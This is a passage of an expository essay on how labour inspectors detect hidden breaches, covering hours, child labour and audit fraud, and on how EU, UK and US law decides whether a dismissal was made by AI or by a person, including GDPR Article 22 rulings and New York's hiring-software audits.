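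Seafarers know when they have broken the rules on hours, but inspectors often cannot rely on them to say so. Of those who answered Bhatia and colleagues' question about motives, 80.2% agreed that they adjusted records to avoid findings at an inspection, and 75.0% to avoid trouble with the company. Reporting excess hours brings them little, because companies mostly question or ignore the reports and add crew in only 22.4% of cases. Earlier research by the same university, published by the ITF Seafarers' Trust, traced the falsification to ships that sail with too few people to do the work legally.

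Software has made it easier to falsify hours. About three quarters of respondents logged their hours in dedicated software, and 93.6% of those said it alerted them when an entry exceeded the limits. Several studies suggest that the alert prompts people to change the entry. Similarly, if a firm's software warned managers that they were approving AI proposals suspiciously fast, some would learn to wait a minute before approving them.

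### Child labour

A minimum-age rule depends on the child's age and the kind of work. The ILO's Minimum Age Convention generally allows ordinary work from 15, light work from 13 and hazardous work from 18, though poorer countries can start at 14 for ordinary work and 12 for light work. In its statistics, the ILO counts any economic work by a child under 12 as child labour. For children aged 12 to 14, it counts work of at least 14 hours a week, or fewer if the work is hazardous.

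In a factory, the main evidence of a child labour breach is the child. The Minimum Age Convention also requires employers to keep a register of workers under 18 with their ages or dates of birth. An inspector who doubts an entry can ask for a birth certificate or call the school, but often there is no certificate. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in 2024 that 150 million children under five had never had their births registered. Doctors can estimate age from teeth and bones, but they can be wrong by two years. Age is a clear measure, but in many places nobody can establish how old a child is.

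Managers can also remove a child from a site more easily than a machine. Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains, interviewed workers at clothing suppliers about visits by private auditors. According to its report *Hidden Harm* (2021), workers at almost all the sites it investigated in India and Myanmar said that managers had hidden adolescents on the premises or told them to stay away that day. Public inspectors who come unannounced give managers less time, but managers can still send a child out through a back door within a minute.

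Factory inspections would miss most child labour even if nobody hid anything. In *Child Labour* (2025), the ILO and UNICEF estimate that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, of whom 54 million did hazardous work. Agriculture accounted for 61%, services such as domestic work and market selling for 27%, and industry, including factories, mines and building sites, for 13%.

The ILO and UNICEF estimated that 72% of child labourers worked for their own families in 2020. A family farm has no payroll or register, and the person giving the orders is the child's mother or father. An inspector who drives past and sees a boy weeding can't tell whether he is helping for an hour after school or working his thirtieth hour that week. In some countries the inspector has no rule to enforce, because the Minimum Age Convention lets states exempt small family holdings that produce for local consumption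 and do not regularly employ hired workers. Children who clean and cook in other people's homes are also hard to observe, because inspectors usually may not enter without consent.

The global estimates therefore come from household surveys rather than inspections, and survey answers depend on who in the family responds. In *Child Labor Variation by Type of Respondent* (2013), Dammert and Galdo compared Peruvian children's answers with those that adults gave about the same children. The two disagreed in 20% of cases, and the national rate of child labour was 17.1 percentage points higher when based on the children's answers, so in nearly all the disagreements the child's answers must have indicated child labour when the adult's did not.

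A randomised experiment in Tanzania found something different. Dillon, Bardasi and colleagues, in *Explaining Variation in Child Labor Statistics* (2012), assigned households to an interview with either the child or an adult, using either a short list of questions or a detailed one. Who answered made no significant difference. The length of the list did matter, apparently because families do not think of tasks such as herding goats as work unless asked about them specifically, so a survey can miscount child labour even when nobody lies. The experiment is the cleaner design, but Tanzanian parents may have had less to hide than Peruvian ones, or less idea that they ought to hide it.

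### Hazards

Safety rules often specify a physical quantity. One American rule requires a guard with openings no wider than half an inch on any fan whose blades turn less than seven feet above the floor. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, and two inspectors will agree on the result. For such breaches, *d* is close to 1 as long as the inspector enters the right room and the employer hasn't fitted the guard just before the visit.

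Noise and dust need instruments. A sound-level meter gives a reading at once, but most limits apply to a whole day's exposure, so a worker may have to wear a small recorder for a shift. For dust, she wears a pump that draws air through a filter, and a laboratory measures what the filter has caught. The inspector then calculates an average weighted by time:

*E* = (*C*₁*t*₁ + *C*₂*t*₂ + …) / 8

Here each *C* is the concentration during one part of the shift and each *t* is the length of that part in hours. The American limit for silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs, is 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Suppose a stonemason breathes 160 micrograms while he cuts stone and 10 during everything else. If he cuts for two hours of an eight-hour shift, his average is (160 × 2 + 10 × 6) / 8, or 47.5, which is legal. Another half hour of cutting raises it to nearly 57, above the limit.

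The measurement is exact, but it covers only one day. An employer who sees the pump can give the mason less cutting to do until the inspector leaves, and the laboratory will correctly report that the exposure was within the limit. To learn about other days, the inspector would have to return unannounced or ask the mason.

In the first half of 2026, Greek health and safety inspectors imposed 14 sanctions per 100 inspections, while labour relations inspectors, who deal with hours and undeclared work, imposed 26. The lower rate for safety could mean that employers obey safety rules more often, or that safety inspectors miss more violations or prefer to give advice.

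Inspectors are least able to measure the hazards that cause disease, which kills far more workers than accidents do. The ILO estimated in 2023 that work causes almost 3 million deaths a year, about 2.6 million of them from disease and 330,000 from accidents. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears several decades after the exposure. By then the worker has retired, the firm may have closed, and inspectors can no longer sample the air the worker breathed. They have to find the breach while it is happening, when no one is ill and workers will not complain because they cannot see or smell the dust, or may not know that it is dangerous.

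Injuries, by contrast, are sudden and obvious to the victim, yet many never reach the official figures. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), Rosenman and colleagues matched Michigan records from the US government's survey of employers with workers' compensation claims and other official lists. The survey missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses, and up to 68% once they allowed for cases missing from every list.

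Employers have good reasons to leave injuries out of their records. A recorded injury may raise their insurance premiums, lose them contracts or prompt an inspection. Some employers also pay a bonus to teams with no recorded accidents, so a worker who reports a broken finger costs his colleagues money. Such underreporting weakens the gains from better targeting. If an inspectorate sends its staff where employers report the most injuries, an employer who conceals them reduces both the chance of a visit and the evidence a visit would find. OSHA's audits of the figures partly addressed this problem.

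### Private factory audits

Clothing brands send private auditors to their suppliers' factories, usually to check the same things as public inspectors. These audits have produced the largest body of data on how often inspected parties deceive inspectors.

Sarosh Kuruvilla and colleagues at Cornell University spent two years persuading brands, suppliers and others to share their audit records in exchange for anonymity. The records cover 40,458 audits in 13 countries over seven years. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that about 45% of the audits were based on false or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, so it was at most about 27% in the other 11 countries together.

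The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage law than the reliable ones, as one would expect if factories falsify records to pass. In one case, an auditing firm reached very different verdicts on the same supplier in the same period. The 45% figure may well be too low, because an audit based on forgeries good enough to fool everybody would be counted as reliable.

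Human Rights Watch describes how suppliers prepare for audits by coaching workers in what to say, keeping double books and hiding child workers. Consultancies in many countries sell help with this, and preparation is easier when the auditor announces the visit in advance. Human Rights Watch also found that an audit could cost as little as $645, which pays for few hours of an auditor's time.

These rates should not be applied directly to public inspectorates. A private auditor cannot force entry or prosecute anyone, and a brand that needs its orders on time may not want to hear bad news. Evidence from pollution control suggests that such incentives matter a great deal. In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat introduced environmental audits by private firms, which the factories chose and paid themselves. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that the audits produced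 unreliable information.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues then tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The instruments and the law stayed the same, but the auditors no longer had to please the factories they inspected.

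### Estimating what inspectors miss

Although inspection records list only the breaches that inspectors found, they can reveal something about the rest, because some inspectors find more than others.

Suppose an office assigns 200 workplaces at random to two inspectors, 100 each. Ana finds a breach at 30 of hers and Ben at 15 of his. Random assignment should have given them about the same number of offenders, and with samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so Ben probably missed about half of what Ana would have caught. The office would report an offending rate of 22.5%, but the true rate is probably at least 30%.

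It could be much higher, since Ana may miss breaches too. Let *v* be the share of workplaces in breach. The share of visits on which an inspector finds a breach is then *v* × *d*. The share on which she finds nothing is

(1 − *v*) + *v*(1 − *d*)

The first term is the honest workplaces, and the second is the offenders she missed. Ana's and Ben's results show that her *d* is twice his, but not how large either is. Their results would be the same whether Ana catches every offender and *v* is 30%, or she catches 60%, Ben catches 30%, and *v* is 50%.

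One way to settle the matter is to send both inspectors, separately, to the same 100 workplaces. Suppose Ana again finds 30 offenders and Ben 15, and nine appear on both lists. Ana has caught nine of Ben's 15, or 60%, so her 30 are probably 60% of all the offenders, and the total is about 50. Between them they found 36, which leaves 14 that neither saw. Rosenman and colleagues used a version of this method, called capture-recapture, on their lists of injuries. The method assumes the two lists are independent. If both inspectors notice the obvious breaches and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

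In *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method that does not require second visits. He applied it to audits by the US tax authority in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991). He estimated two equations together. One uses characteristics such as income and occupation to predict how much a taxpayer evades. The other predicts the fraction of that evasion the examiner detects, and includes a separate term for each of the 43 examiners a year who had handled at least 15 of the cases.

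Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers. On average, examiners found about half of the evasion. For 1985, Feinstein estimated that the true total was 1.96 times the detected amount, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.47 to 2.45. His estimate of all unpaid income tax was very close to the tax authority's existing one, which is somewhat reassuring.

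He asks readers to treat the 50% with caution, and the example of Ana and Ben shows why. Differences between examiners show who is better, but the absolute level comes from assumptions about the mathematical form of the two equations. The method also assumes that examiners never allege evasion where there is none. It gives wrong results if an office sends its best examiners to the worst offenders and the model doesn't account for this, because their high scores then partly reflect where they were sent.

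Konisky and Reenock applied Feinstein's method to a field closer to labour inspection, enforcement of the US Clean Air Act. They studied whether officials overlook more violations in some communities than in others, and found that certain communities are vulnerable to this. Equipment also affects inspections. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* that results changed substantially when Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations.

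All these comparisons work only if at least one inspector sometimes finds the breach. If every inspector overlooks the same thing, their records agree perfectly and the estimate of hidden breaches is zero. An inspectorate could use Feinstein's method to count rubber-stamped dismissals only after some of its inspectors had learned to recognise them.

### What makes a breach visible

Three features account for most of the differences between these rules:

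- **A physical trace.** A missing guard stays missing until somebody fits one, whereas a child can leave the building and last week's overtime exists only on paper. Where a breach leaves nothing behind, the law can require a record of it, as the EU Court did for hours, but then the inspector also has to check the record.
- **An agreed unit.** Hours, years of age and micrograms let two inspectors who see the same facts reach the same verdict. Greek employers who call a waiter a head of department exploit a category that has no such unit.
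- **A worker who knows of the breach and may complain.** She is there on the days when the inspector is not. A mason who cannot tell harmful dust from harmless dust is no use as a witness, and neither is a child of nine who works for her parents.

Being able to complain has to mean more than having a legal right to do so. Seafarers' working hours leave evidence and can be counted, and seafarers know when the limits are broken. Yet most of those surveyed still falsify the record, because telling the truth would hurt them more than the shipowner. A manager who signs whatever the software proposes is in much the same position, since she is best placed to report the breach but also committed it. There is also no agreed unit yet for measuring how far she made the decision herself.

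## When a decision counts as made by AI

Two inspectors may agree on every fact about a dismissal, including the software's proposal, the manager's signature and the four minutes between them, and still disagree about who made the decision. Decisions are not a unit comparable to the hour, because the total depends on what one counts. Anthropic found that in a typical session with its programming tool Claude Code, people make most of the decisions about what to do and the model makes most of those about how to do it. If a person makes one decision to build a payment page and the model makes 99 about how to build it, the model has made 99% of the decisions if all of them count, but none if only the important ones do. Similarly, a manager may decide that a warehouse must lose ten workers and leave software to pick the ten. The manager's decision matters more to the firm, but the workers are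 more affected by the software's choice of whom to dismiss.

### Formal and real authority

Economists' distinction between formal and real authority fits this problem. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people hold the two when the person with the right to decide knows less than her adviser.

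In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects, some of which would do serious damage. Each may or may not learn which projects are good. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, choosing blindly is too risky, so she approves the subordinate's proposal as long as their interests are close enough. She can still refuse it, but she knows too little to have a reason to.

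The same reasoning applies if the adviser is software. Let *E* be the share of cases that a manager knows well enough to decide for herself, and *e* the share of the remaining cases in which the software has a proposal. The software then has real authority over this share of all cases:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

A manager who receives forty proposed dismissals and has time to study four has an *E* of 0.1. If the software always has a proposal, it has real authority over 90% of the dismissals, although she has formal authority over all of them.

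The firm may be content with this. If 95% of the proposals match what the manager would have decided after studying the file, her ignorance changes the outcome in 4.5% of cases, or about two of the forty. Studying a file changes the outcome only when the proposal is wrong. If one proposal in five is wrong, she has good reason to read on, but if one in fifty is wrong, her reading will rarely change anything and she will probably do less of it. Better software therefore lowers *E*, and real authority can pass to the software without anyone deciding to delegate it. To measure *E*, an inspector would have to establish what the manager knew when she signed.

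### One dismissal, step by step

Suppose a warehouse with 400 workers dismisses Marta, who collects goods from the shelves. The warehouse could use AI at six points in that decision, and an inspector would see something different at each.

**Choosing whom to look at.** Software compares the speed of all 400 workers and flags twelve. The manager studies the twelve files carefully and dismisses three people, including Marta. The manager judged every case she received, but the other 388 workers were never at risk, and some of them may have worse records on everything except speed. The inspector would find twelve thorough files. To learn why the software flagged twelve workers, and why it chose these ones, the inspector would need the flagging rule and the data on the other 388.

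**Summarising the file.** Marta's file runs to 200 pages, one of which records that she came back from surgery in March. A language model condenses the file to one page and leaves out the surgery. The manager reads that page carefully and bases the decision on it. If the firm kept the summary, the inspector could compare it with the file without guessing at anyone's thoughts. She would find only the complete file if the firm had deleted the summary, and would naturally assume that the manager had used the file.

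Software may rank the options a manager chooses from. For example, it might offer dismissal, a final warning and a transfer, in that order, and leave out lighter duties. An inspector would see only the option the manager chose, unless the firm had stored what was on the screen.

Software may recommend a dismissal and give reasons. An inspector can easily compare a stored recommendation with the outcome, but a match doesn't show whether the manager agreed with the recommendation or never looked at it. Written reasons help little if the same software drafted them for the manager to sign.

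Some of the real authority over a decision may lie outside the firm. Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that a firm that buys an AI model also gets the limits the vendor trained into it. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. In 20 business scenarios, the later version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. A manager who tells the software about Marta's surgery might therefore get the same recommendation again, and the inspector could find out why only from the vendor, if at all.

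Delegation is fullest when the software decides to end a worker's contract and sends the letter. This is the easiest kind to prove, because the log shows a score and a letter with no human step between them. It is also the easiest to disguise, because the firm only has to add a button for someone to press before the letter goes out.

Marta appeals, and a second manager reviews the dismissal and confirms it after reading the same one-page summary. The inspector would see two signatures and might take them for two separate judgements, although both managers relied on one summary and so missed the same fact.

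Inspectors can most easily see AI's role in a decision when software sends the letter itself. But software that only flagged Marta or summarised her file may have determined the outcome just as firmly, even if a conscientious manager handled her case.

### A scale from 0 to 5

An automation scale is the closest thing so far to a common measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* in June 2026. It lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each, on a six-level scale from AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column of the table below applies these levels to a dismissal.

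| Level | What the AI does | A dismissal at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The manager works from the file alone |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | A model corrects the grammar of the letter |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives it and reviews everything | A model summarises the file and the manager checks the summary |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the choices | A model assembles the case and lists options, and the manager chooses |
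| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | A model picks the worker and writes the case, and the manager approves |
| AL5 | Does everything, with little or no human involvement | Software ends the contract |

Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude "led" uses nearly the same definition as AL4. The scale suits that purpose because a company that rates the same tasks the same way each month will see a trend even if individual ratings are rough.

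The scale would work badly as a legal limit. Epoch AI call their own ratings "quite subjective", and a firm told to stay below AL4 would have a strong incentive to rate its own use of AI as AL3. The levels also measure how much of the work the AI does, not how much it influences the result. A summary is a small part of the work of a dismissal, but Marta may lose her job because of what it left out. And AL4 covers both a manager who corrects a third of the proposals and one who has never corrected any, so the scale misses the difference most relevant to rubber-stamping.

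Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, make similar complaints about stepped scales in general. They also distinguish the authority a firm grants an AI system from the autonomy the system has in practice. A written policy that "managers decide all dismissals" describes only the authority granted.

They propose a continuous score instead, based on how far users delegate to the system, consult it and collaborate with it. They tested the score on a simulated supply chain and found it only weakly linked to costs. They take this as a sign that autonomy is separate from competence, which would make it worth measuring separately. But no firm in the simulation had a reason to make its score look low, as many firms facing an inspectorate would.

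### "Based solely on automated processing"

Legislators have had to distinguish automated decisions from human ones without a unit for measuring delegation. The best-known attempt is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a dismissal plainly does. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, usually with a right to have a human intervene.

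In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They thus rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which an employer could escape the article by having someone click "approve". Guidelines do not bind courts, however, and the leading judgments came five years later.

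In the first of these, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how the ride-hailing company Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found the human review merely symbolic, as OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) puts it. Uber had not shown that its reviewers had real influence, because it had said too little about what they knew and did. The drivers also had no chance to give their side before they lost their work.

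The court looked for the usual signs of a real review, such as an account of the reviewers' work and a conversation with the driver, and held their absence against the company. But two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers, which suggests that such evidence is less conclusive than a time sheet.

In a parallel case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, the same appeal court considered software used at an earlier stage. Ola assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which affected the rides it offered them. The court treated this as automated decision-making and ordered Ola to explain it to the drivers. Drivers receive no letter when they are offered fewer good rides, so there is no signature to examine as evidence that a person made the decision.

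The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA replied in general terms, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

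Under OnLabor's interpretation, a decision can count as automated even if a person takes part, provided that person has no qualitative impact on the outcome. This interpretation treats the decision as made when the algorithm produces the score rather than when a person signs it off. An employer who uses an algorithm to sort staff for promotion and merely approves the result may therefore be breaking the law.

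An employer can still argue that the software did not make the decision. The German court had found that a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost every case, whereas a firm whose managers reject one proposal in ten can deny that they draw strongly on the software. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection when one company produces the score and another makes the decision, but a firm that scores its own staff can be asked for an explanation directly. An employer could also point out that a summary that omits Marta's surgery contains no score. In July 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the GDPR as "open to interpretation" on automated decisions.

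Some authorities have avoided the question of who decided. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery firms Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each over software that scored riders and allocated work. According to OnLabor, the firms had not been transparent enough about the software and had given riders too little opportunity to challenge its results. An official can check transparency by reading what a firm told its riders.

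### Tests that reach further

The EU's AI Act, which is not yet fully in force, regulates the software as a product. It generally treats AI that carries out an employer's functions as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that do not significantly affect the human task, for instance because they only prepare it. Vendors of flagging and summarising tools would benefit from that exception, but it does not cover any system that profiles individuals, which a tool that compares workers' speed almost certainly does. Employers are usually only users of such systems, and their duties are light. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists two, which are to inform workers beforehand and to ensure human oversight. According to OnLabor, nobody yet knows what will count as effective oversight.

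The Platform Work Directive covers fewer workers but more kinds of software. It applies to people who find work through platforms such as delivery apps, and the deadline for writing it into national law was 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Its rules on information cover systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers. A platform cannot avoid these rules by having a person sign off on each decision, because they also cover software that supports human decisions.

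The Directive also requires that a human take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Here the rule does call for a signature. Platforms must employ enough competent people with the authority to overrule the software, and workers can demand a review. A platform that hired one clerk to approve 5,000 closures a day would therefore be in trouble, but one that hired forty and gave them no reason to disagree with the software would be much harder to fault.

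The rights to an explanation and a review in the ILO's Convention No. 193 on platform work, adopted by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, apply where an automated system has "generated" a decision. The word "solely" does not appear, so a worker could argue that software generated a decision even if a clerk then approved it, though the platform could answer that the software had generated only a recommendation.

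De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, argues for a strict reading of the review, under which the reviewer must be able to consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the outcome, and a second automated look at the same data would not be enough. De Stefano advised the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may well read "appropriate human involvement" differently. The spokespersons for employers and workers settled that article in private, so courts will find little on record about what they meant.

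De Stefano also argues that the Convention's ban on unlawful suspensions can cover a platform that quietly stops offering a driver good rides, though the Convention does not expressly mention this practice. If governments accept this reading, the ban will apply to some of what software does before anyone takes a formal decision.

In Britain, the test now in force comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result. This puts the Amsterdam court's question into law but leaves it to be answered case by case. The Act permits many more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people can contest them. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring that closed in September, has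 a wider scope but is not yet policy. According to Littler, it covers technologies that use data about staff "to inform or make decisions affecting workers".

California applies both a narrow test and a broad one. Its privacy regulator's rules, adopted in 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more exact than "meaningful", though the only evidence of what the person analysed may be the firm's own account. The state's employment discrimination rules, also from 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates" a human one, and require employers to keep the related data for four years.

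### What a signature changes

The table applies three kinds of test to four ways of dismissing Marta. The middle column represents the approach of the Amsterdam court and Britain's 2025 Act, and the last column represents tests that use words such as "support", "facilitate" or "inform".

| How the firm dismisses Marta | "Solely automated", read literally | No meaningful human involvement | Software supports or informs the decision |
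|---|---|---|---|
| Software ends her contract and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A manager signs forty proposals without opening one | Not covered | Covered, if somebody can prove it | Covered |
| A manager carefully studies twelve workers whom software flagged | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A manager sorts a spreadsheet by days absent, then decides | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, unless the rule exempts spreadsheets |

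A requirement of meaningful human involvement is much better targeted than a literal reading of "solely", but it brings back the problem of proof, and a firm can prepare for an inspection by recording minutes spent and pages opened. Tests of human review would have to determine whether such records can distinguish real judgement from the appearance of it. Wording such as "inform" removes the problem of proof, because an inspector needs to show only that the manager had the software's output in front of her.

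Employers object, with some justification, that this wording covers ordinary software. Time clocks, payroll programs and searches of old e-mails all inform decisions about dismissal. *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), by the Finnish trade union office Finunions, cites survey results from the EU agency Eurofound showing that software monitors the performance of 19% of workers in the EU and allocates tasks to 18%. An EU survey of small and medium-sized firms, cited in Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), found that 42% already use AI or algorithmic management. Most of these firms have done nothing that a limit on AI delegation is meant to stop.

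A very wide rule also gives an inspectorate little help in choosing which firms to visit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 firms rubber-stamp dismissals and that the rule covers 900 firms, including all 50. An inspector who visits covered firms at random will find one of the 50 on one visit in 18 on average, compared with one in 20 if she ignored the rule and picked from all 1,000.

Earlier drafts of the California privacy regulator's rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the regulator dropped those words after businesses raised this objection. In October 2025 the state's governor vetoed a bill to restrict automated dismissals, partly because its duty to notify workers would have applied to innocuous tools. As a compromise, New York City's hiring law covers software that substantially assists a decision, but employers are left to judge what is substantial.

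The strength of the objection depends on what the rule requires a firm to do. A ban on software that "informs" dismissals would be absurdly broad, since it would cover even a time clock. A duty to keep what the software produced is much less burdensome, and California already imposes one under its discrimination rules, which explicitly exempt spreadsheets, calculators and similar tools. Under such a duty, the warehouse would have to keep the list of twelve and the summary that omitted the surgery, regardless of who signed the letter. A stricter test could then apply to the dismissal itself, and an inspector could use those records to apply it.

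The EU may soon have to choose between these designs for all workers. In its December 2025 resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament asked the Commission for legislation on algorithmic management. The Commission intends to respond with a Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" among its aims. At the end of November 2026 the Commission had not yet presented the proposal, and the responsible commissioner hoped for early December. The law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission has not confirmed whether the act will be one directive or several.

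Finunions reports that trade unions want the Act to guarantee that people keep the authority to make employment decisions. If the text guarantees only formal authority, employers can comply by having people sign off on decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano ask for protections that would be harder to fake, including independent review and a right to know which data and criteria shape a decision. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, so that a firm could not answer questions about the summary of Marta's file by saying that another company's model wrote it.

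## What disclosure rules and public registers have revealed

An inspectorate that wants to know which firms and agencies delegate decisions to AI could begin by asking them. The US safety regulator did something similar in 1996, when it surveyed workplaces about their injuries and fined employers for false answers. Several governments have since asked about AI, mostly without threatening fines for false answers.

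### New York's law on hiring software

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Every year, these employers must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law does not ban tools with poor results. Posting an audit reveals that the employer uses such a tool, so the postings together amount to a public register spread across employers' websites.

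New York City's AI hiring law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count under the city's rules: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds. Each depends on how much a recruiter trusts a score, which an outsider cannot see. As a result, two employers can use the same tool and only one may have to publish an audit.

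In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants, much as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so shops and warehouses may differ. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

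Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the report where the students did not find it, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell which of these is true. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many employers should have posted an audit. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

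The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law had therefore changed that firm's behaviour, but its website would look the same as that of a firm that ignored the law.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously favourable. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Lawyers might well advise clients not to post a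 bad ratio, because it would help anyone suing them for discrimination. Such a suit can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

### The audit of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law. But applicants rejected by software are poorly placed to complain, because they rarely know that the employer used it, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. Those who did want to complain might not have got through. When the New York State Comptroller's office audited the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025, 75% of its test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

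The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. If all of those were real, the department had detected at most 6% of them, even though anyone could read the documents online. The comparison shows only that the auditors found more potential problems than the department did. Both may have missed other breaches, especially among employers that posted nothing.

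Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 public audit reports by November 2024, more than a year after enforcement began. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would show an inspector the score the software gives a candidate, but not how much the recruiter relies on that score, which determines whether the law applies.

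### Asking managers in a survey

Managers have one less reason to stay silent in a statistical survey, because answering it does not expose their firms to a fine. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that algorithmic management software is widespread in both the United States and Europe. For its survey, the polling firm Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at workplaces with 20 or more people between June and August 2024.

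The countries differ much more in how firms use the software. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that 67% of American firms use software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain together and 1% in Japan. The figures for rewarding good performance were 83% in the United States and 13% in the European countries.

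Two thirds of American firms reported using software to "sanction poor work performance", one of the 15 uses the survey covered, but the software does not necessarily decide the punishment. The OECD's definition includes software that only partly automates a manager's task or merely collects data for it, and the software need not involve AI. A firm could count if its software cuts bonuses automatically, or if its managers use a personnel program to issue warnings they have carefully considered.

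The survey asked about the same uses everywhere, so its wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 67% and 4%. Stan writes that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The OECD's own brief is more cautious and mentions regulation alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and how much they consult each other. Managers may also differ in how candidly they answer. A European manager who suspects that automated sanctions are illegal has some reason to answer no, or to think of the same software as a filing system.

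Other surveys give very different totals. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compares one that found algorithmic management in 14.5% of European firms with another that put the average at 51.3%, and advises caution because the surveys asked different people different questions. An inspector could not use any of these totals to decide which firm to visit. In the OECD's survey, 27% of managers who use the tools reported that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers in that position may have little real authority over decisions that are formally theirs.

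### Registers of government AI

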